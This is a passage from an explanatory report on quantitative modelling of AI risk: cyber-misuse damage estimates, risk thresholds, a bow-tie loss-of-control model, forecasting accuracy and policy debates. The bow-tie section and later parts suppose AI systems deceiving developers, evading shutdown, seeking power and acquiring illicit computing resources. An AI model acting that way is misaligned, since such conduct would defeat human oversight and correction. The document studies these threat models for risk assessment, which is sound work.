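
1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The team's categories allowed 560 combinations, of which it kept nine, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state.
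2. Break each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate those factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability that are relevant to each factor. So far these are all benchmarks.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if AI reached a given level on the benchmark.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

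For crimes that people commit with AI, the calculation has four factors:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

One scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, in which criminals lock the company's data and demand payment. The baseline has 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success causes about $0.8 million of harm, mostly in recovery costs. That makes 2,000 attempts, 128 successes and $102 million of damage a year.

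The 6.4% is itself a product of probabilities, one for each stage of an attack and each conditional on the previous stage having worked. In this model, an attack fails if any stage fails, and no stage can partly succeed.

The team also checked whether the baseline was plausible. With these figures, each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. The total would be $600 million for the roughly 3,000 people the team thinks work in this trade. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the worldwide total for 2024 at $813 million, so the baseline is at least the right order of magnitude. Nobody can check the effect of AI in the same way, because no data link benchmark scores to crime.

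### Turning a benchmark score into a parameter

The researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from security competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of real software flaws, which the researchers ranked by difficulty with a language model's help. Each factor depends on one of these benchmarks, and experts estimate it by assuming that a particular task in that benchmark is the hardest one an AI can solve.

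Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the team had to convert their scores into one number that roughly summarises an uneven set of abilities. The best system it found on BountyBench had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47, and these ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would take the sum past 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The system had failed 12 of those tasks but solved three much harder ones.

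The models have three settings:

- **Baseline.** AI can't solve even the easiest of the chosen tasks.
- **Current.** AI is as capable as the best systems of October 2025. This setting is now more than a year out of date.
- **Saturated.** AI can solve the hardest of the chosen tasks.

The last two settings assume that attackers can use the AI without safeguards and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates.

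Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. The team then fitted a curve to each answer, as described earlier, and ran the simulation.

### Results for one scenario

The table shows the results for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, obtained with the simulated experts. Each cell gives the most likely value and, in brackets, the range that contains the middle 90% of the simulated values.

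| | Current AI | Saturated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |
| Total damage per year, including ransoms | $103m ($9m to $1.75bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

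The current figure of $103 million and the baseline of $102 million aren't comparable, so their similarity doesn't show that AI added nothing. The baseline was calculated by multiplying best estimates together, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose mean is higher. To measure the effect of AI, the team simulated the baseline too and compared the means.

The ranges are also easy to misread, since the $1.75 billion is a high estimate of the damage in an average year, not the damage in a bad year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that a few extreme attacks could account for much of the expected harm and that experts find these hard to factor into their estimates.

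The estimate's range widens from about $1.7 billion for current AI to $2.9 billion for saturated AI. In relative terms it narrows, with the top of the range falling from 199 times the bottom to 96 times. The human experts' distributions had longer tails at higher capability, even after the team adjusted for overall width. The simulated experts' distributions didn't, which is a reason to distrust their ranges for AI that doesn't exist yet.

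### Results across the nine scenarios

Saturated AI raised the expected damage well above the level for current AI. Current AI raised it above the baseline in seven scenarios, most of all in email fraud by amateurs. According to the simulated experts, AI could already help amateurs write personalised messages and research their victims. However, neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the benchmarks cover this scenario poorly.

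The estimate fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, for two reasons. The simulated experts expected current AI to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which could lower the mean even where they expected AI to make no difference. In an earlier section's example, a range from 2 to 20 with a most likely value of 5 had a mean of 7. Lowering only the highest value, from 20 to 8, would cut the mean to 5.

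The estimates for the other scenarios may also be too low, because the simulated experts gave a lower total than the human experts for ransomware. In places, the human experts expected an increase over ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions but thinks they can help to rank risks.

No single factor explains the increases. The team calculated each factor's contribution using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio by which it rose. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised the chance of success by half, the number of attackers would account for 63% of the increase and the chance of success for 37%. The largest contributor varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. According to the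 simulated experts, more attempts would attract the police, and groups lacked the infrastructure to make them.

### Which inputs cause the uncertainty?

The team used the Borgonovo index to find out which factor caused most of the spread. The index measures how much learning one factor's true value would change the distribution of the total, on average.

Suppose there are either 10 or 20 attackers, and each does either $1 million or $3 million of damage, with all four combinations equally likely. The total is $10 million, $20 million, $30 million or $60 million, each with a probability of 25%. Learning that there are 10 attackers leaves only $10 million and $30 million, at 50% each, so each of the four probabilities rises or falls by 0.25. The index is half the sum of the sizes of these changes, or 0.5. Learning that there are 20 attackers also gives 0.5, and so does learning the damage per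 attacker. A factor that had no effect on the total would score 0, and the maximum is 1.

In the nine cyber models, all four factors scored about the same, so better data on just one of them would not help much, as noted in the first section. But the index covers only uncertainty about the inputs, so it can't show how much the range would grow if the models included defenders who adapt, or a kind of attack nobody has tried.

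### Has the risk crossed a threshold?

A regulator may care more about whether a risk has become intolerable than about the exact damage. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using a Bayesian network to judge when a risk has become intolerable. They reviewed the limits that AI companies set for themselves and found that most depend on vague words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few companies give numbers. Magic's limits, for example, include a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks for an expert. An early OpenAI framework suggested a doubling of an operator's productivity as a threshold, but a later version dropped that threshold.

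The final variable in the proposed network is the level of risk, with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. Other variables describe what AI can do, how attackers behave and how well defences work. New evidence about any of these changes the probability of each risk level. Suppose the network gives a 5% chance that the risk is intolerable. A safety test result that would occur 80% of the time if the risk were intolerable, and 20% of the time otherwise, would raise that probability to 17%.

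Someone still has to decide whether 17% is high enough to stop a release and how much harm is intolerable. Jackson and colleagues regard the second as a societal question rather than a statistical one.

Jackson and colleagues use phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain information or money, as their worked example. In one experiment they cite, 54% of people clicked on links in messages that an AI system had researched and written, the same share as for messages written by human experts. Ordinary phishing messages got 12%. An industry group recorded about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 275,000 in the same quarter of 2020. To use these counts, a modeller would have to estimate how much of the increase would have happened without AI. Jackson and colleagues suggest variables for the network but don't fill in its probability tables, so it has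 no result to compare with SaferAI's.

Both approaches use Bayesian networks, but SaferAI's simplified networks work only from benchmark scores to damage. Jackson and colleagues also want to reason backwards, for example from a wave of successful attacks to the AI ability that probably caused it. The forward calculation can be enough for checking a limit. If a regulator set the limit at $1.75 billion of expected damage a year, then under the ransomware model, current AI would have a 5% chance of exceeding it, and saturated AI would have a higher chance.

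*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that a limit like this may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and that risk is especially hard to estimate for rare, severe events. The wide ranges in the cyber models would make it easy for a company to choose a low figure.

### A bow-tie model of losing control

Safety engineers draw bow-tie diagrams with one dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Each path has barriers that might stop it. In a bow-tie model from June 2026, the central event is humanity losing control of advanced AI by 2070.

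The model has six causes. It multiplies the chance that each one arises by the chance that every barrier against it fails, then adds up the results. The table uses the model's central inputs:

| Cause | Chance that it arises | Chance that all its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
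| AI deceives its developers | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI evades shutdown | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People use AI as a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
| Total (before rounding) | | | 12.4% |

The model also gives each input a range. A Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 runs produced a median of 12.8%, and nine in ten results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

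This interval is narrow mostly because the simulation draws the inputs independently. With 23 inputs, high values for some usually offset low values for others. The total would be 4.3% if every input took its lowest value and 30% if every input took its highest. Some inputs should move together, because the same barrier appears more than once. For example, better alignment techniques protect against three of the causes, but the simulation draws their chance of failure separately for each one.

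The causes overlap. An AI may deceive its developers to gain power and avoid shutdown, yet the model treats these as mutually exclusive causes and adds them. A fifth of the total comes from people using an obedient AI as a weapon, which is a serious danger but isn't a loss of human control.

The inputs come from published estimates rather than a new elicitation. The 15% for self-improvement, for instance, draws partly on Carlsmith's 65% chance that advanced systems become feasible and on Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI. Ord's figure is for an existential catastrophe, so it already includes a judgement about whether the barriers hold, but the model then multiplies by the chance that they fail. For shutdown, the claim that about 65% of power-seeking AIs would resist is attributed to Carlsmith, although neither of the two 65% figures in his six steps measures this. According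 to the notes, the ranges for many barriers are inferred because the sources have no direct figure.

The model's close agreement with expert opinion is weak evidence that it is right, because its inputs were partly chosen from the same opinions it was later compared with.

The sensitivity test has a similar weakness. Changing the chances of all six causes together produced results between 8.2% and 17.9%, while changing the alignment barriers produced results between 11.5% and 14.1%. This doesn't show that alignment matters less, because the causes affect every path and the alignment barriers affect only three. The range from changing the causes is also three times as wide as the published interval, even though every barrier was left unchanged.

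The right side of the diagram shows six consequences, each with a severity score out of ten. The model's expected severity is 1.85, which the paper takes as a sign that safeguards would limit the damage after a loss of control. But the paper's formula for this figure includes the roughly 87% chance that no loss of control happens. Without that factor, the central inputs give an expected severity of about 14, which exceeds ten because the formula adds the scores of all six consequences. The same inputs imply about a 3% chance that humanity ends up marginalised, disempowered or extinct by 2070, which is easier to compare with Carlsmith's 5% than a severity score is.

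### Pricing disasters that nobody has seen

All these models start from a list of things that can go wrong. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues point out that it is much easier for engineers to specify how a nuclear plant might fail than how a general-purpose AI might. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend the list. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats.

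The precedent is American terrorism insurance. The government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, given details such as the time of day and wind direction, though no such attack had happened there. The insurers did not have to estimate how likely the attack was, so this is a precedent only for estimating losses, the easier half of the underwriters' job.

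Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping the two teams independent because a vivid story can seem more probable than it is, particularly to the person who wrote it. Each added detail also makes the exact story less likely, so an underwriter has to price a class of similar events rather than a single event, such as a bomb on a particular corner.

To add up the losses, Carpenter and colleagues start from a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance:

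X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the random number of disasters up to time *t*, each Z is the random loss from one disaster, and X(t) is the total loss. In the simplest version, disasters happen at a constant average rate and the size of each loss is independent of the others.

Suppose serious AI-assisted cyberattacks happen an average of once every ten years and cost an average of $20 billion each. In one decade, there is a 37% chance of no attack, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. A simulated decade might have two attacks costing $5 billion and $31 billion, for a total of $36 billion. Over many simulated decades, the average loss is $20 billion per decade.

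Now suppose the writers imagine a failure of the electricity grid that has never happened. The underwriters think it would happen once a century and cost $500 billion. This adds $50 billion to the expected loss for the decade, bringing the total to $70 billion. An insurer who looked only at past events would miss more than two thirds of the expected loss, and would have a 90% chance of getting through the decade without a grid failure that revealed the omission.

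The answer now depends mostly on the underwriters' least certain number. If the grid failed once in 1,000 years instead, grid failures would add only $5 billion. Carpenter and colleagues offer a process rather than an estimate of AI risk, and they accept that it can't remove this kind of uncertainty. A constant rate also fits AI poorly because AI's abilities change from year to year, but more complicated versions of the model can let the rate vary.

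### From cybercrime to extinction

SaferAI's cyber results provide little direct evidence about the risk of extinction or loss of control. They are estimates of average annual damage from attacks that happen many times a year. Because extinction can happen only once, adding up ransomware losses doesn't give its probability.

The method also becomes harder to apply. A cyber model starts from existing crime and estimates how much AI adds to it. If a type of attack has never happened, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it can't give a useful estimate. Murray and colleagues hope to extend their method to loss of control, but they note that baselines apply differently there. They don't claim the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. A gradual loss of human influence would probably raise the same difficulty.

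Cybercriminals already want to break into computers, so the main question is how much better AI makes them at it. Much of the disagreement about loss of control is over whether an AI would try to take power at all, which a benchmark of hacking skill can't measure.

Such a benchmark could still inform one step of a longer argument, since an AI that wanted power might get it partly by breaking into computers. But respondents in Froolow's survey already gave an out-of-control AI an 85% chance of getting the means to do a lot of damage. Even if the cyber models showed that this was certain, the overall estimate, which multiplies the probabilities of the six steps, would rise by less than a fifth. Evidence that AI would struggle to get those means could lower the estimate by much more.

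The cyber models help show how much certainty to expect. SaferAI's estimates for one familiar crime span a factor of about 200, even with data from police records, insurance surveys and known ransom payments. The bow-tie model's estimates span a factor of only 1.3, though it covers an event that has never happened and runs to 2070.

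## Can the models be tested, and should policy rest on them?

The bow-tie model gives a 12.8% chance that humanity loses control of AI by 2070. If people are still in control after that date, the outcome would favour the bow-tie model over a rival with a 60% risk by about two to one, because the bow-tie model gave it an 87% chance and the rival 40%. A rival with a 1% risk would do slightly better than either. That single outcome can't separate the models much further, and if a catastrophe happens instead, the test result comes too late to help prevent it.

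Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models are meant to help people avoid the events that would validate them. Researchers therefore have to test parts of a model, or properties that don't depend on the final outcome.

### Tests that don't need a catastrophe

Researchers can already measure some of the models' inputs. In an uplift study, they recruit novices, give them unrestricted access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a task such as a hacking challenge. Suppose a modeller assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one stage of an attack from 10% to 30%, but in a trial it rises to only 15%. The modeller can correct that number, though the trial doesn't show how many novices would launch such an attack. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the trial result with the model's estimate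 before adding the result to the model, because afterwards the two would agree automatically.

Modellers can also run a model on past years and compare its output with recorded damage. This is hard for cybercrime because estimates of the damage vary widely and public lists of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. It will get harder as criminals start to use AI routinely, because nobody will be able to observe what they would have achieved without it.

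Sensitivity analysis measures how much the final estimate changes when an input changes. In Carlsmith's six-step calculation, raising the probability of the third step (safe systems are much harder to build) from 20% to 80% raises the estimate from 2.6% to 10.3%. Raising the sixth (disempowerment is an existential catastrophe) from 80% to 100% raises it only from 4.3% to 5.4%. An error in the sixth step therefore matters less, and a researcher with limited time should study the third.

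The cybercrime modellers used Shapley values to divide an increase in damage among its causes, and the same method can divide a disagreement between two people. In the three-step version of the argument, Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5% and Soares's to 77%, a gap of 72 percentage points. If someone starts with Carlsmith's figures and replaces the last one with Soares's, the answer rises by 17 points. If they replace the other two first, replacing the last one adds 61 points, because it now multiplies larger numbers. The Shapley value is the average over all six possible orders:

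| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems become feasible | 65% | 85% | 8 points |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 27 points |
| The unsafe ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 37 points |

A modeller can repeat this with other people's answers and see whether the steps keep the same order of importance. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a stable order would show that the model is internally coherent. It wouldn't show that the model is accurate, since a model that leaves out a major route to catastrophe can still produce a stable order.

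Another test is to have two teams model the same scenario separately and compare their results. In cybersecurity, both teams can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to check that they mean the same thing by each step. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control, so two teams might disagree without being able to tell where.

### Who has forecast AI progress accurately?

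Risk models depend on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and some of those forecasts can now be checked against what happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding regular forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away and recording which kinds of forecaster do best. Modellers could then use that record to weight longer-range forecasts.

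The largest record so far comes from the 2022 persuasion tournament, where 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
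| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more, but both overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

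Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is some support for pooling, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

Todd found errors in the same direction in an October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts. Most forecasters expected AI systems to take until the end of 2026 to reach 80% reliability on tasks that take a person three hours, but the systems reached that level in April. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had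 given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and reports that it seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, though only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Events also moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had considered extreme. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Todd chose which forecasts to review, so this is weaker evidence than a tournament with fixed questions.

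Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, who predicted the best results of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one programming benchmark and underestimated it by 20 points on a hacking benchmark.

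The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects in the world. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They were also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", a question closer to the subject of a risk model than any benchmark score is. They gave this a 30% chance, and it happened.

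### Carlsmith's first two premises in late 2026

Carlsmith gives a 65% chance to his first premise, that it will be possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that are advanced, able to plan and strategically aware (APS). Most of this has already happened. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. AI agents plan and carry out long tasks. Strategic awareness is harder to establish, because a system that can describe the uses of power may not use that knowledge when it plans.

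Carlsmith gave an 80% chance to the second premise, that there are strong incentives to build such systems. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, several months before superforecasters had expected them to reach $90 billion. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of narrow programs might do the same work, but the companies now compete to sell general-purpose agents.

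Raising the probabilities of the first two premises to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged would increase Carlsmith's original estimate from about 5% to 9.9%. However, those four are conditional on the systems arriving at some point before 2070. If the systems arrive early in that period, people will have had less time to learn how to make them safe, so a modeller who updates the first two probabilities should also reconsider the other four.

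This is the closest the argument has come to an outcome test, but it hardly separates Carlsmith from Soares. Carlsmith gave the feasibility step a 65% probability and Soares gave it 85%, so its coming true favours Soares by only 1.3 to 1. They disagree mainly about the other two steps, which account for 64 of the 72 percentage points between their overall estimates.

### Why a good record on capabilities isn't enough

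The Forecasting Research Institute compared individual participants' short-run accuracy in the persuasion tournament with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations that were all close to zero. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI benchmarks and also gave higher estimates of the risk from AI, but this doesn't show that their risk estimates are more accurate. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and the next large group will come due in 2030, so a relationship could still emerge.

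Someone can correctly predict every benchmark score and still be wrong about whether AI systems will seek power, whether people will notice in time, or how governments will respond. Touzet and colleagues similarly treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than as measurements of risk.

Statistics on harm from AI concern the right subject but come from weaker technology. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* considers extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far. There are too few to establish a trend, and any trend would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction. But such a trend would describe present systems, while the worry is about systems that may exist in a few decades.

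### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise but object to governments acting on the results. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

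The first way is to count similar cases, as car insurers do with past accidents, but human extinction from AI has no close equivalent. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution don't show whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The second way is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often a catastrophic one should occur, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics.

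That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to extinction. They also illustrate a statistical problem with two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. The first is clearly better, but the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to show the difference reliably with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record while overstating tiny risks ten-thousandfold.

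This matters for a dispute between 1% and one in a million, but much less for one between 5% and 50%, where about 20 comparable events would usually be enough to show which forecaster is worse. Carlsmith and Soares disagree on that second scale, but their forecasts are hard to score because there aren't 20 comparable events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Pooling forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

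They conclude that governments should choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, and say governments should reject them. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

Another reader raised the problem that even an accurate probability doesn't show what a policy would change, which a government needs to know. For an asteroid, a government can compare the risk if people do nothing with the risk if they try to deflect it. With AI, companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that do as they are told, so it isn't clear what "doing nothing" would mean. A single p(doom) includes some guess about future safety work but doesn't show how much additional work would change the risk. A risk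 model can at least make that guess a separate input.

### A probability with no uniquely correct value

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better evidence could one day make the estimates reliable. A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, is more pessimistic. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives nearly the same figure based on the available evidence. The probability of a giant asteroid impact is canonical, even without a recent impact, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it. The essay argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't canonical, and that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't make it so.

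The essay first argues that new evidence may never settle the disagreement. Evidence should change someone's estimate of the risk only if it is more or less likely to appear when a catastrophe is coming than when one isn't. Suppose one person puts the risk at 10% and another at 90%. If another year without a disaster is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, neither should change their estimate. Some news may push their estimates further apart. If a new AI system finds many security flaws, one person may conclude that AI capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them, while the other expects the scare to bring regulation in time to prevent a catastrophe.

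The essay's second argument is that if catastrophe means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, nobody can confirm it by watching for any fixed length of time, since humanity might recover later. A program that has to stop at some point and label each simulated future "doom" or "not doom" must therefore mislabel some. People can reduce these errors only by building more of their own assumptions into the program.

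The second argument applies to Carlsmith's last step but not to the Forecasting Research Institute's question about a tenth of humanity dying within five years, which could be settled by counting deaths. The first argument depends on the rival theories fitting all the evidence so far equally well. Many theories of AI catastrophe also include claims that researchers can study now, about how training shapes a system's goals or how institutions respond to accidents. The evidence is therefore unlikely to fit every theory equally well, though the differences could be small enough for the disagreement to last for decades.

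The essay proposes that people with rival theories agree in advance on an observable event that would have to precede a catastrophe, such as an AI autonomously acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources. If the event has a 40% chance of happening within ten years under one theory and 2% under the other, its occurrence would favour the first by 20 to one. They must also agree on whether the event should raise or lower the estimated risk. The experts who built the warning-shot tree thought extinction more likely if a warning shot happens, but someone who expects a warning shot to produce effective laws could think it less likely.

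### Deciding without a number

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that explicit forecasts let people see who has been right about AI progress and hold forecasters to account. It treats probabilities as a supplement to scenarios and qualitative predictions.

A broader reply is that a government has to act on some estimate of the risk, even if it never states one. In the earlier policy example, safety testing removes a quarter of the risk, but its drawbacks are as bad as 0.5 percentage points of extra risk, so testing is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. A minister who accepts those figures but rejects testing because of its drawbacks is acting as though the risk is below 2%. If the minister writes down an estimate, such as 1%, critics can ask where it came from and which step to dispute, which is much harder to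 do if the minister just calls the danger speculative.

This reply supports stating probabilities, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is reliable. The minister's decision depends only on whether the risk is above or below 2%, so a range of 5% to 50% would settle it as well as an exact figure would. A range of 0.1% to 10% includes 2%, so the minister would need some other reason for choosing, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about the burden of proof.

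### The Reactor Safety Study

American nuclear regulators had a similar dispute in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The commission then appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its accident probabilities, though the group couldn't tell whether they were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. The review group nevertheless thought the method was sound and recommended using it more widely.

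Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. Its ranking of dangers was therefore useful even though its estimate of the total risk was in doubt.

The study could draw on failure records for many of the valves and pumps in a reactor. Modellers of AI takeover have nothing similar for most of their inputs, so their stated ranges are probably too narrow as well.

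### What the rules require, and what the evidence can support

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to estimate and model the systemic risks of their most advanced systems. Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, calls for "state of the art" methods, which the code doesn't define. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus among researchers about what those methods are. California's SB 53 requires developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and publish their assessments and the protections tied to them. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks and report critical incidents. These rules largely leave the choice of method to the companies, which could satisfy them with very different models.

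The evidence best supports using risk models to rank safeguards. A ranking can hold even when the estimate of total risk is far off, as the nuclear case shows, and modellers can check whether it changes when they alter the model's inputs or structure. The main danger is that a model omits a risk. If it leaves out gradual loss of human influence, for example, a safeguard against that loss will appear worthless.

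Setting a threshold is more demanding, because an estimate close to the limit has to be accurate in absolute terms. For familiar crimes such as ransomware, a regulator could compare the top of an estimated range with the limit and revise the model as new attacks occur. For extinction, nobody can show that the true risk is below a limit of 1% when the estimate is 0.9%. A limit on something measurable, such as how much an AI system helps novices in an uplift study, would be easier to enforce, though someone would still have to judge how much help is too much.

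No current risk model can show that an advanced AI system is safe from causing a catastrophe. That would require an upper bound on the risk from every route to catastrophe, including routes nobody has listed. Touzet and colleagues examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. Engineers can offer such guarantees when they understand how each component works. AI developers train their systems instead of designing the internal workings by hand, and can't yet explain those workings well enough to offer similar guarantees. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI whose safety people can verify, so that regulators wouldn't have to rely on probabilities alone for the worst outcomes.

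## Do the models influence specialists more than the public?

Specialists use risk models far more than the public does, mostly to say where they disagree. There is less evidence that the models have changed what specialists believe, and very little that they have changed decisions. A researcher can use Carlsmith's six steps to discuss the risk without changing their own estimate, and a funder that does revise its estimate can still make the same grants.

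### Carlsmith's reviewers

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, commissioned the reviews of Carlsmith's report. Most reviewers used Carlsmith's division of the problem into steps. Even Soares, who objected to that structure, gave a probability for each step. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* shows no total for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept the division.

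The reviewers gave these figures after reading the report, so the figures can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. The best-documented change is in Carlsmith's own estimate, which he doubled.

Other researchers adopted the steps as a vocabulary. Froolow built a survey on them, the MTAIR team turned them into a calculator, and Meyer used the report to test AMTAIR. People who had never built a model also seem to have found this way of thinking useful. After *Will AI end everything?*, a conference talk on how to guess the probability, the most common feedback was that listeners felt they could think about the question themselves instead of deferring to others. However, they had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, so they were not a representative sample of the public.

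### Paying to have one's mind changed

In 2022 the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed, offered large prizes to anyone who could change its estimates:

| Question | The fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will loss of control cause an existential catastrophe, if human-level AI arrives by 2070? | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
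| Will human-level AI arrive by 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Will it arrive by 2100? | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The contest was close to an ideal test of influence, because the fund had written down its beliefs in advance and said what depended on them. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, expected that a large error in the fund's views would affect how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. A panel of superforecasters would check the judging and could recommend extra prizes for entrants the fund had wrongly passed over.

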